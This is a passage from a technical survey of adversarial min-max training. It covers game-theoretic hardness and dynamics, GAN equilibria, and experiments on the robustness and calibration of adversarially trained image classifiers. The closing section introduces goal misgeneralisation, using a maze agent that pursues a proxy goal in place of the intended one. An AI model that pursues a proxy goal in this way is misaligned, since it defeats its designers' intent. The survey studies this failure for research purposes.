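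They prove that finding such a point is PPAD-complete when constraints tie the players' choices together. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Its best-known member is computing a Nash equilibrium. A second theorem, which doesn't rely on any assumption about complexity classes, covers algorithms that learn about the game only by querying the loss and its gradient. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of queries that is exponential in at least one of the dimension, the steepness or smoothness of the loss, and 1/ε. Minimising a single loss is far easier. Gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a constant multiple of L/ε queries, and L/ε is about 100 in the example.

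The 2020 result had limited relevance to ordinary adversarial training because it relied on joint constraints, and in ordinary training the opponent's options do not depend on the model's parameters. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended the hardness to losses that are linear in each player's choice, but kept joint constraints. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removed them, showing that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each parameter of both players can take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

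These theorems show that no method can solve every smooth game efficiently, assuming that PPAD problems have no efficient solution, but the games that arise in practice may be easier. Bernasconi and Castiglioni note that many algorithms converge at polynomial rates if the loss is concave in the opponent's choice. The heavily penalised search of Sinha and colleagues meets this condition.

### The game f(x, y) = xy

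Gradient training can fail even when the saddle point is obvious. Let the loss be xy, which is linear in each player's choice and therefore both convex in x and concave in y. The pair (0, 0) is a saddle point, because the loss is 0 whenever either number is 0. If both players follow their gradients continuously, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)=-2xy+2xy=0.$$

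The pair stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium and circles it forever, with no pull towards the centre.

Real training takes discrete steps, which make matters worse. With steps of size η, simultaneous updates give

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

For η = 0.1, every step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √1.01, so it grows about 145-fold after 1,000 steps. With half the step size and twice as many steps, it still grows 12-fold. If the players take turns, so that the opponent responds to the updated x, the quantity x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, and the pair stays bounded but does not converge.

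The model's guarantee therefore depends on when training stops. If the opponent can choose any y between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is |x|. As the learners move around a circle of radius 0.5, this loss rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back twice per turn, although their average position is exactly the equilibrium.

### Potential and rotating parts

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, explain which games rotate. They stack the gradients of the players' losses, each with respect to that player's own parameters, into one vector ξ. In the game xy, the model's loss is xy and the opponent's is −xy, so ξ = (y, −x). They then take the matrix H of derivatives of ξ and split it into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

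$$H=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(H+H^{\top}),\qquad A=\tfrac12(H-H^{\top}).$$

If A is zero everywhere, the players together descend a single function, called the potential. For f = x² − y², the potential is x² + y², and both players move straight to 0. If S is zero everywhere, as for f = xy, the length of ξ stays constant, so the players move in circles.

Most games combine the two parts. In f = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, a weak pull towards (0, 0) accompanies a rotation ten times as strong. Continuous play spirals inwards, but the strong rotation means that simultaneous steps converge only if they are very small. Each step multiplies the distance from (0, 0) by 0.995 for a step size of 0.01, by 1.02 for 0.032 and by 1.35 for 0.1. Balduzzi and his co-authors observed the same pattern of very slow convergence, slow divergence and rapid divergence in their experiments.

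Their remedy, symplectic gradient adjustment, replaces ξ with ξ + λAᵀξ. In the game xy, the extra term moves both players straight towards the equilibrium. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by 0.906, so 100 steps reduce it by a factor of about 20,000. In a small GAN experiment with data in 16 clusters, simultaneous gradient training first produced samples from only some of the clusters and later switched between clusters, while the adjusted method learned the correct distribution.

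Consensus optimisation and optimistic descent also counter the rotation. Consensus optimisation adds λHᵀξ, which shrinks the gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues show that it can converge to the maximum of a loss that both players are supposed to minimise, because the gradient is zero there too. Optimistic descent uses the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. In their test on a game like xy, its best runs were faster than those of the symplectic adjustment, but it diverged for learning rates outside 0.3 to 1.2. The symplectic adjustment can converge to an unstable point if λ has the wrong sign, and Balduzzi and colleagues do not analyse points that are stable in some directions and unstable in others.

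A faster opponent can also help the two learners converge. In f = −x² + 5xy − y², the opponent's best reply to x is y = 2.5x, so the worst-case loss is 5.25x² and the best first move is x = 0. If both players learn continuously at the same rate, they loop around (0, 0), but if the opponent learns twice as fast, they spiral into it. Jin and colleagues prove that as the opponent's relative speed grows without limit, the stable resting points become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. For any fixed ratio of speeds, there are games where this fails. They also analyse a model that takes a step only after the opponent has come within ε of its maximum. This procedure approaches a stationary point of the worst-case loss, up to an error proportional to ε. The multi-step search of Mądry and colleagues tries to approximate this procedure, but nobody can verify that it comes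 within ε of the maximum.

### Spurious fixed points

Neural networks can also stop training at points that are not equilibria of the underlying game. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each player's parameters pass through a smooth function before entering a simple game such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that the equilibrium requires a model to choose between two actions with equal probability, and that a parameter θ determines the probability of the first action. The gradient for θ is proportional to the slope of that probability as a function of θ, so θ stops moving where the slope is zero, even if the probability there is 0.2 instead of 0.5. The paper proves that training from a random starting position can have a positive probability of ending at such a spurious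 point.

From other starting points, continuous play in the two-action games typically runs in closed loops, and discrete steps drift outwards, as in the game xy. Flokas and colleagues prove that averaging over the whole history recovers the equilibrium in some of these games. For networks, this means keeping many past versions and choosing one at random for each use. Averaging their weights would produce a different function, as in the example of the network with weights (0, 0).

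### The slack in a minimax value

If training reaches a saddle point, the value at that point limits the worst loss among the opponent's options but need not determine the loss on each option.

Suppose the opponent chooses between inputs a and b. No model can achieve a loss below 0.3 at a, but some achieve 0.01 at b. The opponent picks a, and the value of the game is 0.3. A model with losses of 0.3 at a and 0.01 at b is at equilibrium, but so is a model with a loss of 0.3 at both, since the opponent gains nothing by switching to b. If deployment consists entirely of b, the second model has thirty times the loss of the first, although both guarantee a loss of at most 0.3 on either input. Training may not remove this difference, because a model whose opponent always picks a never trains on b.

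*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) states the general facts for finite zero-sum games. All equilibria have the same value, and any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. At equilibrium, every input that the opponent picks with positive probability has a loss exactly equal to the value, since otherwise the opponent would drop it. The inputs that the opponent could pick but doesn't have a loss of at most the value.

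Minimising regret removes the slack in this example, because a loss of 0.3 at b means a regret of 0.29 there. The slack returns when some regret is unavoidable. If no model can get its regret at a below 0.1, minimising the maximum regret still allows any regret up to 0.1 at b. Adding the average loss over both inputs to the objective, with a small weight, would favour the model that does better at b, though it could slightly raise the worst-case loss in games where the two goals conflict.

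The equilibrium places no upper limit on the loss at an input c that the opponent cannot produce. If the loss at c changes from 0 to 10, both inequalities in the definition of a saddle point still hold. The guarantee for a Go program trained by self-play therefore covers at most the strategies available to its copies, and the guarantee for a language model trained against an attacker model covers at most the prompts that the attacker can generate. Even these guarantees require a true equilibrium, and during training the model is exposed only to the strategies that the opponent has found.

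### What a GAN's equilibrium guarantees

In a GAN, the value of the game measures a distance between two distributions. The original objective is

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{real}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_G}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where x is now an image, D(x) lies between 0 and 1, and P_G is the distribution of the generator's images. Without any limit on the discriminator, its best reply is

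$$D(x)=\frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{P_{\text{real}}(x)+P_G(x)}.$$

Arora and colleagues credit this formula to the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced GANs. Substituting it turns the objective into twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus 2 log 2. That divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose half the real photographs show deer and half show foxes, but the generator produces only deer, which are otherwise perfect. The ideal discriminator outputs 1/3 for deer and 1 for foxes, and the objective is −0.95. If the generator also produced the right share of foxes, the objective would fall to its minimum of −1.39 and the discriminator would output 1/2 for every picture.

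This ideal result assumes unlimited data. An unlimited discriminator can memorise a finite set of training photographs. Arora and colleagues show that even for a simple bell-shaped distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distribution and a sample drawn from it is log 2, the largest possible value. Such a discriminator would give the worst possible score to a generator that had learned the true distribution, and a perfect score to one that reproduced the training photographs.

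A discriminator with p parameters generalises much better but guarantees less about how close the two distributions are. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, about p/ε² examples are enough for its measured distance on the sample to come within ε of its distance on the full distributions. The same theorem implies that this discriminator cannot detect a lack of variety, because it cannot distinguish the true distribution, to within ε, from one that contains only about p/ε² different images. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, that is a million images, ignoring the constants. More training images do not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity. The theorem does not prove that real generators lack variety, but Arora and his co-authors report that follow-up experiments confirmed the problem.

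The discriminator's weakness also helps an equilibrium to exist. If generators can produce nearly any single image, a mixture of about p/ε² of them and a discriminator that always outputs 1/2 form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing. A single generator network can replace the mixture if it has on the order of p² parameters, up to logarithmic factors. This does not contradict Farnia and Ozdaglar, whose generators are too restricted to fool the discriminator. In practice, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, which rewards recognisable and varied images, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN five times as large reached 7.34, and real photographs score 11.24.

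A larger class of discriminators can detect more differences but needs more data to generalise. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that the measured distance between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, provided that weighted sums of the available discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. Its generalisation guarantee, however, requires a small enough set of discriminators. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a small measured distance may therefore mean either that the generator is good or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

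In the wildlife survey, even at an ideal equilibrium, the generator would reproduce photographs from the old camera sites but none from a new site with different vegetation. For a picture that neither the old cameras nor the generator could produce, the formula for the ideal discriminator gives 0/0. The discriminator could therefore give any output at equilibrium, including 0.99 confidence that the picture came from an old camera.

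## Experiments on image classifiers

The theorems do not determine how a trained network behaves on inputs outside their assumptions. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for image classifiers, where they can easily alter or replace the test images. The results cover how often the networks are wrong and how confident their predictions are.

### The standard attack

In the usual test, an attack can change each colour value in the CIFAR-10 test photographs by up to 8 levels out of 255, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used. Their network, the reference point in 2018, classified 87.3% of the images correctly when they were unaltered and 45.8% after a twenty-step attack.

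Many later defences reported higher accuracy under attack, but those results did not hold up against better attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard that scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. In a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, which Carlini used in a data-extraction exercise for language models, the best model scores 71.07% under attack and 93.27% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of what robust networks lose in discriminating power, ranks a deeper network by Bartoldson and co-authors first by June 2026 but does not give its score, so the record is now somewhat above 71%.

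The gain since 2018 is larger than the difference between the two numbers, because AutoAttack is stronger than the older search. Still, changes that a person would barely notice can cause nearly three photographs in ten to be misclassified. Progress may also have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, took 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all published between 2018 and 2024.

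Each score depends on the attack as well as the model. When *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out one of the four attacks and tested on a quarter of the images, its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Sampling error on 10,000 test images adds an uncertainty of about 0.9 points either way.

### Larger and different alterations

Accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation limit grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network scores 46.95% under AutoAttack at a limit of 8 levels, 33.30% at 12, 22.29% at 16 and 11.48% at 32, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

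How the limit measures changes to an image matters as well as its size. RobustBench keeps a separate list for attacks that may move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, with colour values from 0 to 1. Such an attack could change a single colour value by about 128 levels, well over the 8-level limit. Changing every value by 8 levels moves the image by 1.74, which exceeds the Euclidean limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so training against one gives no guarantee for the other.

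*Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, evaluated ten leaderboard models trained against the 8-level limit. It reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, which is apparently the accuracy lost when the attacker can also use other measures of distance. The standard deviation across models was only 1.8 points, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to one training recipe. However, ten models from one leaderboard are a narrow sample, and many of them share an architecture.

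### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on their training images far better than attacks on new images from the same source. Tian and Mao (2023) note in *On Robust Overfitting* that the error on attacked CIFAR-10 images can fall almost to zero for the training set while being as high as 44.19% for the test set. With ordinary training and unaltered images, training error also falls almost to zero, but test error is only about 4%.

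Part of the reason is that the training objective only has the opponent search within 8 levels of each training image. Two different photographs usually differ by much more than that, so the search never reaches the neighbourhood of a test image. The network has to generalise to that whole neighbourhood, because an attacker needs only one point in it that the network misclassifies. As a rough illustration, suppose there were 1,000 independent ways to alter a test image, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a mistake. A random alteration would almost never succeed, but an attacker who could try them all would succeed 63% of the time.

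Longer training makes the gap worse, a finding Liu and colleagues credit to Rice and co-authors in 2020. In standard adversarial training, robustness on test data starts to decline shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Stopping training at that point worked at least as well as the usual remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on the parameters and simple data augmentation. Liu and colleagues found the same decline when the opponent had a Wasserstein budget instead of a limit per image.

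More training data helps. The two best models in the 2024 copy of the leaderboard each trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set. This agrees with a theoretical result by Schmidt and co-authors that robust classification can require many more examples than ordinary classification, even for very simple distributions.

Tian and Mao looked for a further cause in the attacks themselves. At intervals during adversarial training, they froze the network and used it to generate attacks on every training and test image. They then trained another network from scratch, by ordinary training, on the altered training images and measured its error on the altered test images. Because this second network was not attacked during training, its error indicated how hard the altered data were to learn from.

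On CIFAR-10, that error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 19% to 48.99%. On handwritten digits, where robust overfitting did not occur, the error stayed low throughout. When the strength of the penalty on large parameters was changed, the error and the amount of robust overfitting rose or fell together.

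Late in training, then, the opponent produces alterations from which even a new network generalises poorly. Tian and Mao link this to the directions of the alterations, which differ more and more between nearby inputs as training continues, even though the alterations get smaller. A theorem in their paper gives a weaker guarantee when the directions are more dispersed. Their experiments establish a correlation, but the cause remains disputed. They cite two earlier explanations that seem to contradict each other. In one, the cause is fitting examples with a large adversarial loss, and in the other it is fitting examples with a small one. Most remedies so far recover only a few percentage points.

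### Test images far from the training data

If a network's robustness on an image depends on having trained on similar images, then test images that resemble the training data should be harder to attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using networks trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. They measured the distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, comparing features from a late layer of a network instead of raw pixels. They then attacked the test images the network classified correctly.

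Attack success rates tended to rise with distance from the training data on all three datasets, whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one. Overall, attacks succeeded on 6.4% of clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), 9.7% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 37.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 also had by far the largest estimated divergence between training and test data. This comparison across datasets is weaker evidence than the trend within each one, because there are only three datasets, the attack limits differed, and the ranking of the other two by divergence depends on the distance measure.

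In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the digits slightly before attacking them. With pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each value x with αx + β, which lowers the contrast and can add a grey background. The network still classified at least 98% of the changed digits correctly, but it lost most of its robustness. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, the attack's success rate rose from 9.7% to 75.2%. Lower contrast makes the same alteration relatively larger, so they also tried reducing the limit on the attack's alterations in proportion to the contrast. With the reduced limit, the success rate rose only to 15.2%.

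Both figures fit a simple pattern. The table sorts the settings by the brightest value an attacker can give a black background pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Contrast α | Added grey β | Attack limit | Brightest possible background pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.20% |
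| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |

In Zhang and colleagues' other settings, the background could reach at least 0.40 and the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time. Their results for clothing images follow almost the same order. During training, the opponent could never raise a black pixel above 0.30, so the network was never trained on brighter backgrounds. The attacks may therefore succeed because they leave the uncertainty set, much as robustness collapsed just beyond the trained limit in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. This would also explain why the distance from the changed digits to the training data barely increased.

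In this experiment, accuracy on unaltered images carried over to slightly paler digits, but robustness did not. Zhang and colleagues report very similar results for networks trained with certificates, including the Wasserstein method of Sinha and colleagues, whose bounds cover only alterations of the examples used to compute them. Zhang and colleagues also cite an attack by Song and co-authors that starts from images made by a generative model instead of test photographs, and interpret its success in the same way.

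### Unseen domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested networks on a larger change than paler digits, using kinds of image that were entirely absent from training. They used four image collections, each divided into domains. In PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome shows everyday objects in different styles, VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, as in this report's running example.

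They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out, without adapting the model to it. Half of the training loss came from unaltered images and half from attacked images, in which each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels out of 255, much less than the usual 8. The table gives AutoAttack results for this method, in per cent. The two "surviving" columns give the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack, calculated as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

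| Collection | Accuracy under attack, familiar | Accuracy under attack, unseen | Surviving, familiar | Surviving, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0 | 56.7 | 82 | 75 |
| OfficeHome | 52.3 | 34.0 | 73 | 65 |
| VLCS | 58.8 | 47.1 | 74 | 68 |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9 | 4.0 | 74 | 14 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, which is fair for the first three collections. Accuracy under attack fell by 12 to 19 points, but mostly because the networks made more mistakes on the unseen images even without an attack. The remaining correct answers were nearly as hard to overturn as before. Ordinarily trained networks scored below 1% under attack in every unseen domain.

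The conclusion fails on the wildlife photographs in TerraIncognita. Attacks overturned about a quarter of the correct answers at familiar camera locations and 86% at unseen ones. Accuracy under attack in familiar domains was almost the same on TerraIncognita as on OfficeHome, so an engineer could not have predicted the failure from that number. Visual similarity would not have helped much either, because Alhamoud and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity between sets of images did not correlate well with how far robustness transferred between domains.

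They also observe that a method that is more robust in the familiar domains is more robust in the unseen one. This holds on all four collections for the two adversarial methods they compared. On TerraIncognita, however, the more robust method reached only 5.5%.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from unseen domains, where nobody was attacking:

| Collection | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
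|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 |

This was somewhat unexpected, because earlier studies had suggested that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which should help with paintings and sketches. They had also found that such networks are a better starting point for new tasks. Alhamoud and colleagues reconcile the findings by noting that those studies continued training on data from the new task. Adversarial training may therefore help an engineer who has labelled photographs from the new camera site, but an engineer without them should expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat.

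Certified results look more favourable. Using randomised smoothing, Alhamoud and colleagues found that certified accuracy also carried over to unseen domains, for both pixel changes and deformations such as rotation and scaling. In a medical application with a real shift, adversarial training greatly improved the transfer of robustness and reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. It is hard to tell in advance whether a deployment will resemble the medical case or the wildlife case.

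### What a list of shifts can establish

The result on TerraIncognita shows that robustness to small changes does not always survive a change of domain. When robustness does survive in an experiment, that supports only a claim about shifts like the one tested.

*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested models at several severities of the same kind of shift. A model that led at one severity could lose its advantage when the shift became only slightly stronger, and large pre-trained models were brittle in the same way. An evaluation at one or two severities can therefore rank two models in the wrong order for the severity they meet in deployment.

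The error margins in such studies are also easy to misread. The 0.9-point margin that Alhamoud and colleagues give for PACS under attack is the variation between four training runs on the same data. It does not measure variation between domains, which is far larger.

Researchers choose benchmark shifts because the data exist or because earlier models failed on them. Since the shifts aren't a random sample, passing tests on them doesn't establish a limit on how often a model would fail on others. Even if 20 shifts were drawn at random from all those a model might encounter, passing all 20 tests would show only, with 95% confidence, that the model would fail on at most about 14% of possible shifts.

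### Training for low confidence near noise

The adversarial confidence enhanced training of Hein and colleagues applies the min-max idea to confidence itself. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{loss}(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\max_{\lVert u-z\rVert_\infty\le 0.3}\;\max_k\,\log\hat P(k|u)\Big].$$

Here z is a noise image and P̂(k|u) is the probability the network assigns to class k for image u. The opponent starts from z and changes each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find the image on which the network is most confident about any class. Training then lowers that confidence. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1, when all classes are equally likely.

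Hein and colleagues made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from uniform random noise. They blurred both kinds, because natural images vary smoothly, and then restored the contrast. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and noise images. The adversarial search took 40 steps.

For comparison, they trained other networks to have low confidence on the noise images themselves, without searching around each image. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks.

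| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise without search | Noise with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Most confident image found near noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

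The third row is the strongest evidence for the min-max objective. Without the search, the network learned to be uncertain about noise but was almost certain about images close to the noise. Adding the search kept confidence near the minimum there, even under a test attack of 200 steps, five times as many as in training. The extra term did not increase the error on ordinary test images, which was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training.

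On real images from other datasets, the benefit depended on how closely they resembled the training images. When the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 78% of the house numbers also pass with ordinary training, but only 12% pass with the new method. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other objects, about 71% pass with either method. Training on noise seems to make a network less confident on images that lack the structure of its training data, but photographs of unfamiliar objects have that structure.

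The other networks mostly behaved the same way. For a network trained on handwritten digits, average confidence fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on clothing images, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on handwritten letters. For a network trained on house numbers, confidence on photographs of classrooms fell from 0.722 to 0.148.

The last row of the table is more surprising because the network never trained on attacked photographs. Its average confidence on them fell to 0.633, but 59% would still pass the 95% threshold. Hein and colleagues call this drop an interesting side benefit, but it is too weak to serve as a defence.

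The method also did better in the scaling test. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, though it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Within the valid range of pixel values, the share of scaled images classified with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for the network trained on house numbers.

In the camera example, this method would help with a broken lens or a corrupted file. It helps less with an otherwise normal photograph of a badger if the training data contained no badgers.

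### Confidence on attacked images

Noise has no correct label, so low confidence is always appropriate. An attacked photograph of a deer still shows a deer, and standard adversarial training teaches the network to label it correctly with high confidence. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (Stutz et al., 2020) instead trains the network to have low confidence on altered images, so that a user can reject them.

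*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) compares these and other methods on CIFAR-10. It measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with a sign to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Positive numbers in its results mean overconfidence, although the printed formula has the opposite sign. The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, so its findings are provisional.

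Under the standard multi-step attack, ordinary training produced severe overconfidence, with a gap of 0.85 when each pixel could change by at most 0.02. Adversarial training reduced the gap considerably, partly by making the network less confident. The method of Stutz and co-authors brought the gap closest to zero, but it did so by lowering confidence regardless of accuracy, so a small gap does not mean that the network recognised the altered images.

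Cheng and colleagues then reversed the attack. Their opponent keeps the answer correct and makes the network as unsure as possible, by minimising

$$-\log\hat P(y|x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat P(k|x+\delta).$$

The first term preserves the right answer y, and the second pulls all K probabilities towards equality. With λ = 5 and ten classes, the right class has a probability of 0.25 at the minimum, and each of the others has 0.083. In one example, an ordinary network correctly classified an image of a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After the reversed attack, it still classified the image as a Samoyed, but with 2.3% confidence.

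At a limit of 0.03, the reversed attack produced gaps of −0.69, −0.72 and −0.24 on three ordinarily trained architectures. It hardly worked when the attacker prepared the images on one architecture and used them against another. Standard adversarial training gave some protection, because it raises the lowest confidence in the neighbourhood of each image. Methods that teach low confidence on altered images were more vulnerable, because the attack lowers their confidence further. Training on both kinds of attack worked well against both.

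In these experiments, the lesson about attack types applies to confidence as well as error. A network defended against overconfidence can still be vulnerable to underconfidence.

### Certified calibration

A certificate that an image keeps its label says nothing about its confidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound the confidence as well. Their method applies to any trained classifier whose outputs are differentiable, and it needs no adversarial training. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and considers every alteration of Euclidean size up to R. For bin k, the claimed bound on the gap between accuracy and average confidence is

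$$\text{measured gap}_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR.$$

The second term allows for sampling error in a bin of m_k images, with an error probability α of 5%. The third limits how far confidence can move, using L_k, the steepest rate at which confidence changes with the input for any image in the bin. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin that no alteration can move it out of the bin.

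Suppose a bin holds 100 images, the measured gap is 0.05, L_k is 1.5 and R is 0.1. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.34. With an average confidence of 0.85, accuracy under attack could be as low as 0.51. With 1,000 images, the sampling term would shrink from 0.14 to 0.04, but the third term would stay the same.

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image tasks with R = 0.1, a small distance compared with the 1.74 that the 8-level limit allows on CIFAR-10. When test and calibration data came from the same distribution, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for their main type of network. The figure was 34% to 48% for two simpler methods, which estimate the bound from altered calibration images. The bounds were loose, on average about 0.3 to 0.5 from the measured gap in most of these tests.

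On three tasks whose training and test data differ, the bound held less often. It held in at most 93% of bins for the main networks and in 23% to 57% for a smaller convolutional network, depending on the attack. This is expected because the sampling term assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution.

The derivation also doesn't fully justify the word "certified". The method estimates L_k from the gradient at each original image, but the gradient can be steeper elsewhere within the allowed distance. In the treatment of accuracy, the sampling term limits the error from having few images, but not the number of answers an attack can change. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step, and its results are best read as measured tendencies.

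### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of answers instead of a single confidence. An engineer chooses a target, such as including the true species in the set 90% of the time. For each labelled photograph kept out of training, the engineer records a score equal to one minus the probability that the network gives to the true species, then finds the value Q that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new photograph contains every species with a probability of at least 1 − Q. If Q is 0.7, a photograph with probabilities of 0.5 for deer, 0.35 for fox and 0.15 for badger gets the set {deer, fox}.

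The 90% guarantee holds for any classifier, however poor. It requires only that the new photograph and the held-out ones be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An attack breaks this condition and lowers the probability the classifier assigns to the true species, so the set omits that species more often than planned.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, restore some of the protection by attacking the held-out photographs too. This raises the scores and therefore Q, which makes the sets larger. If Q rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the set in the example above would contain all three species. When the held-out and new photographs undergo the same attack, they are exchangeable again and the original guarantee holds.

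Nobody knows an attacker's strength in advance, so Qian and Xing ask how far it can differ from the strength used for calibration while the result stays within a tolerance around the target, such as 88% to 92%. Their theorem gives, to a first approximation, a range of attack strengths that meet this condition. The range is wider for a larger tolerance and narrower for a network whose probabilities change steeply with the input. According to the theorem, calibrating on stronger attacks moves the range upwards without changing its width. In their experiments, the range also widened, an effect the approximation does not capture.

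The guarantee comes from the held-out data, not from adversarial training, but adversarial training makes the prediction sets more informative. A set that lists every class always contains the right one, so the guarantee is useful only when the sets are small. On four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adversarially trained networks produced much smaller sets under attack than ordinarily trained ones.

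The experiments used only one-step attacks in training and testing. Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 10 more points of accuracy under a twenty-step attack than under a one-step attack, so an attacker using more steps could probably push the coverage below the measured range. Qian and Xing report that an existing method based on randomised smoothing missed its target in preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, under an attack of 8 levels.

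Attacking the old held-out photographs would not make them exchangeable with photographs from a new camera site. The engineer would need labelled photographs from the new site, and could calibrate on those directly.

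## Experiments on agents in mazes and in Go

An agent takes a series of actions to earn a reward. Unlike the image classifiers of the previous section, it can fail on unfamiliar inputs by skilfully doing something its designer did not want. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. named this failure goal misgeneralisation in 2022. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies whether training against an opponent prevents it, and explains the problem with a mouse in a maze.

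The mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner earns almost as much as one that looks for the cheese. In a new maze with the cheese elsewhere, the corner-running mouse still finds its way around the walls to the corner, but misses the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, one that nearly always leads to the same behaviour as the true goal during training. "Goal" here describes only the agent's behaviour, so the argument does not depend on what its network represents internally.

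### Two theorems about the wrong goal

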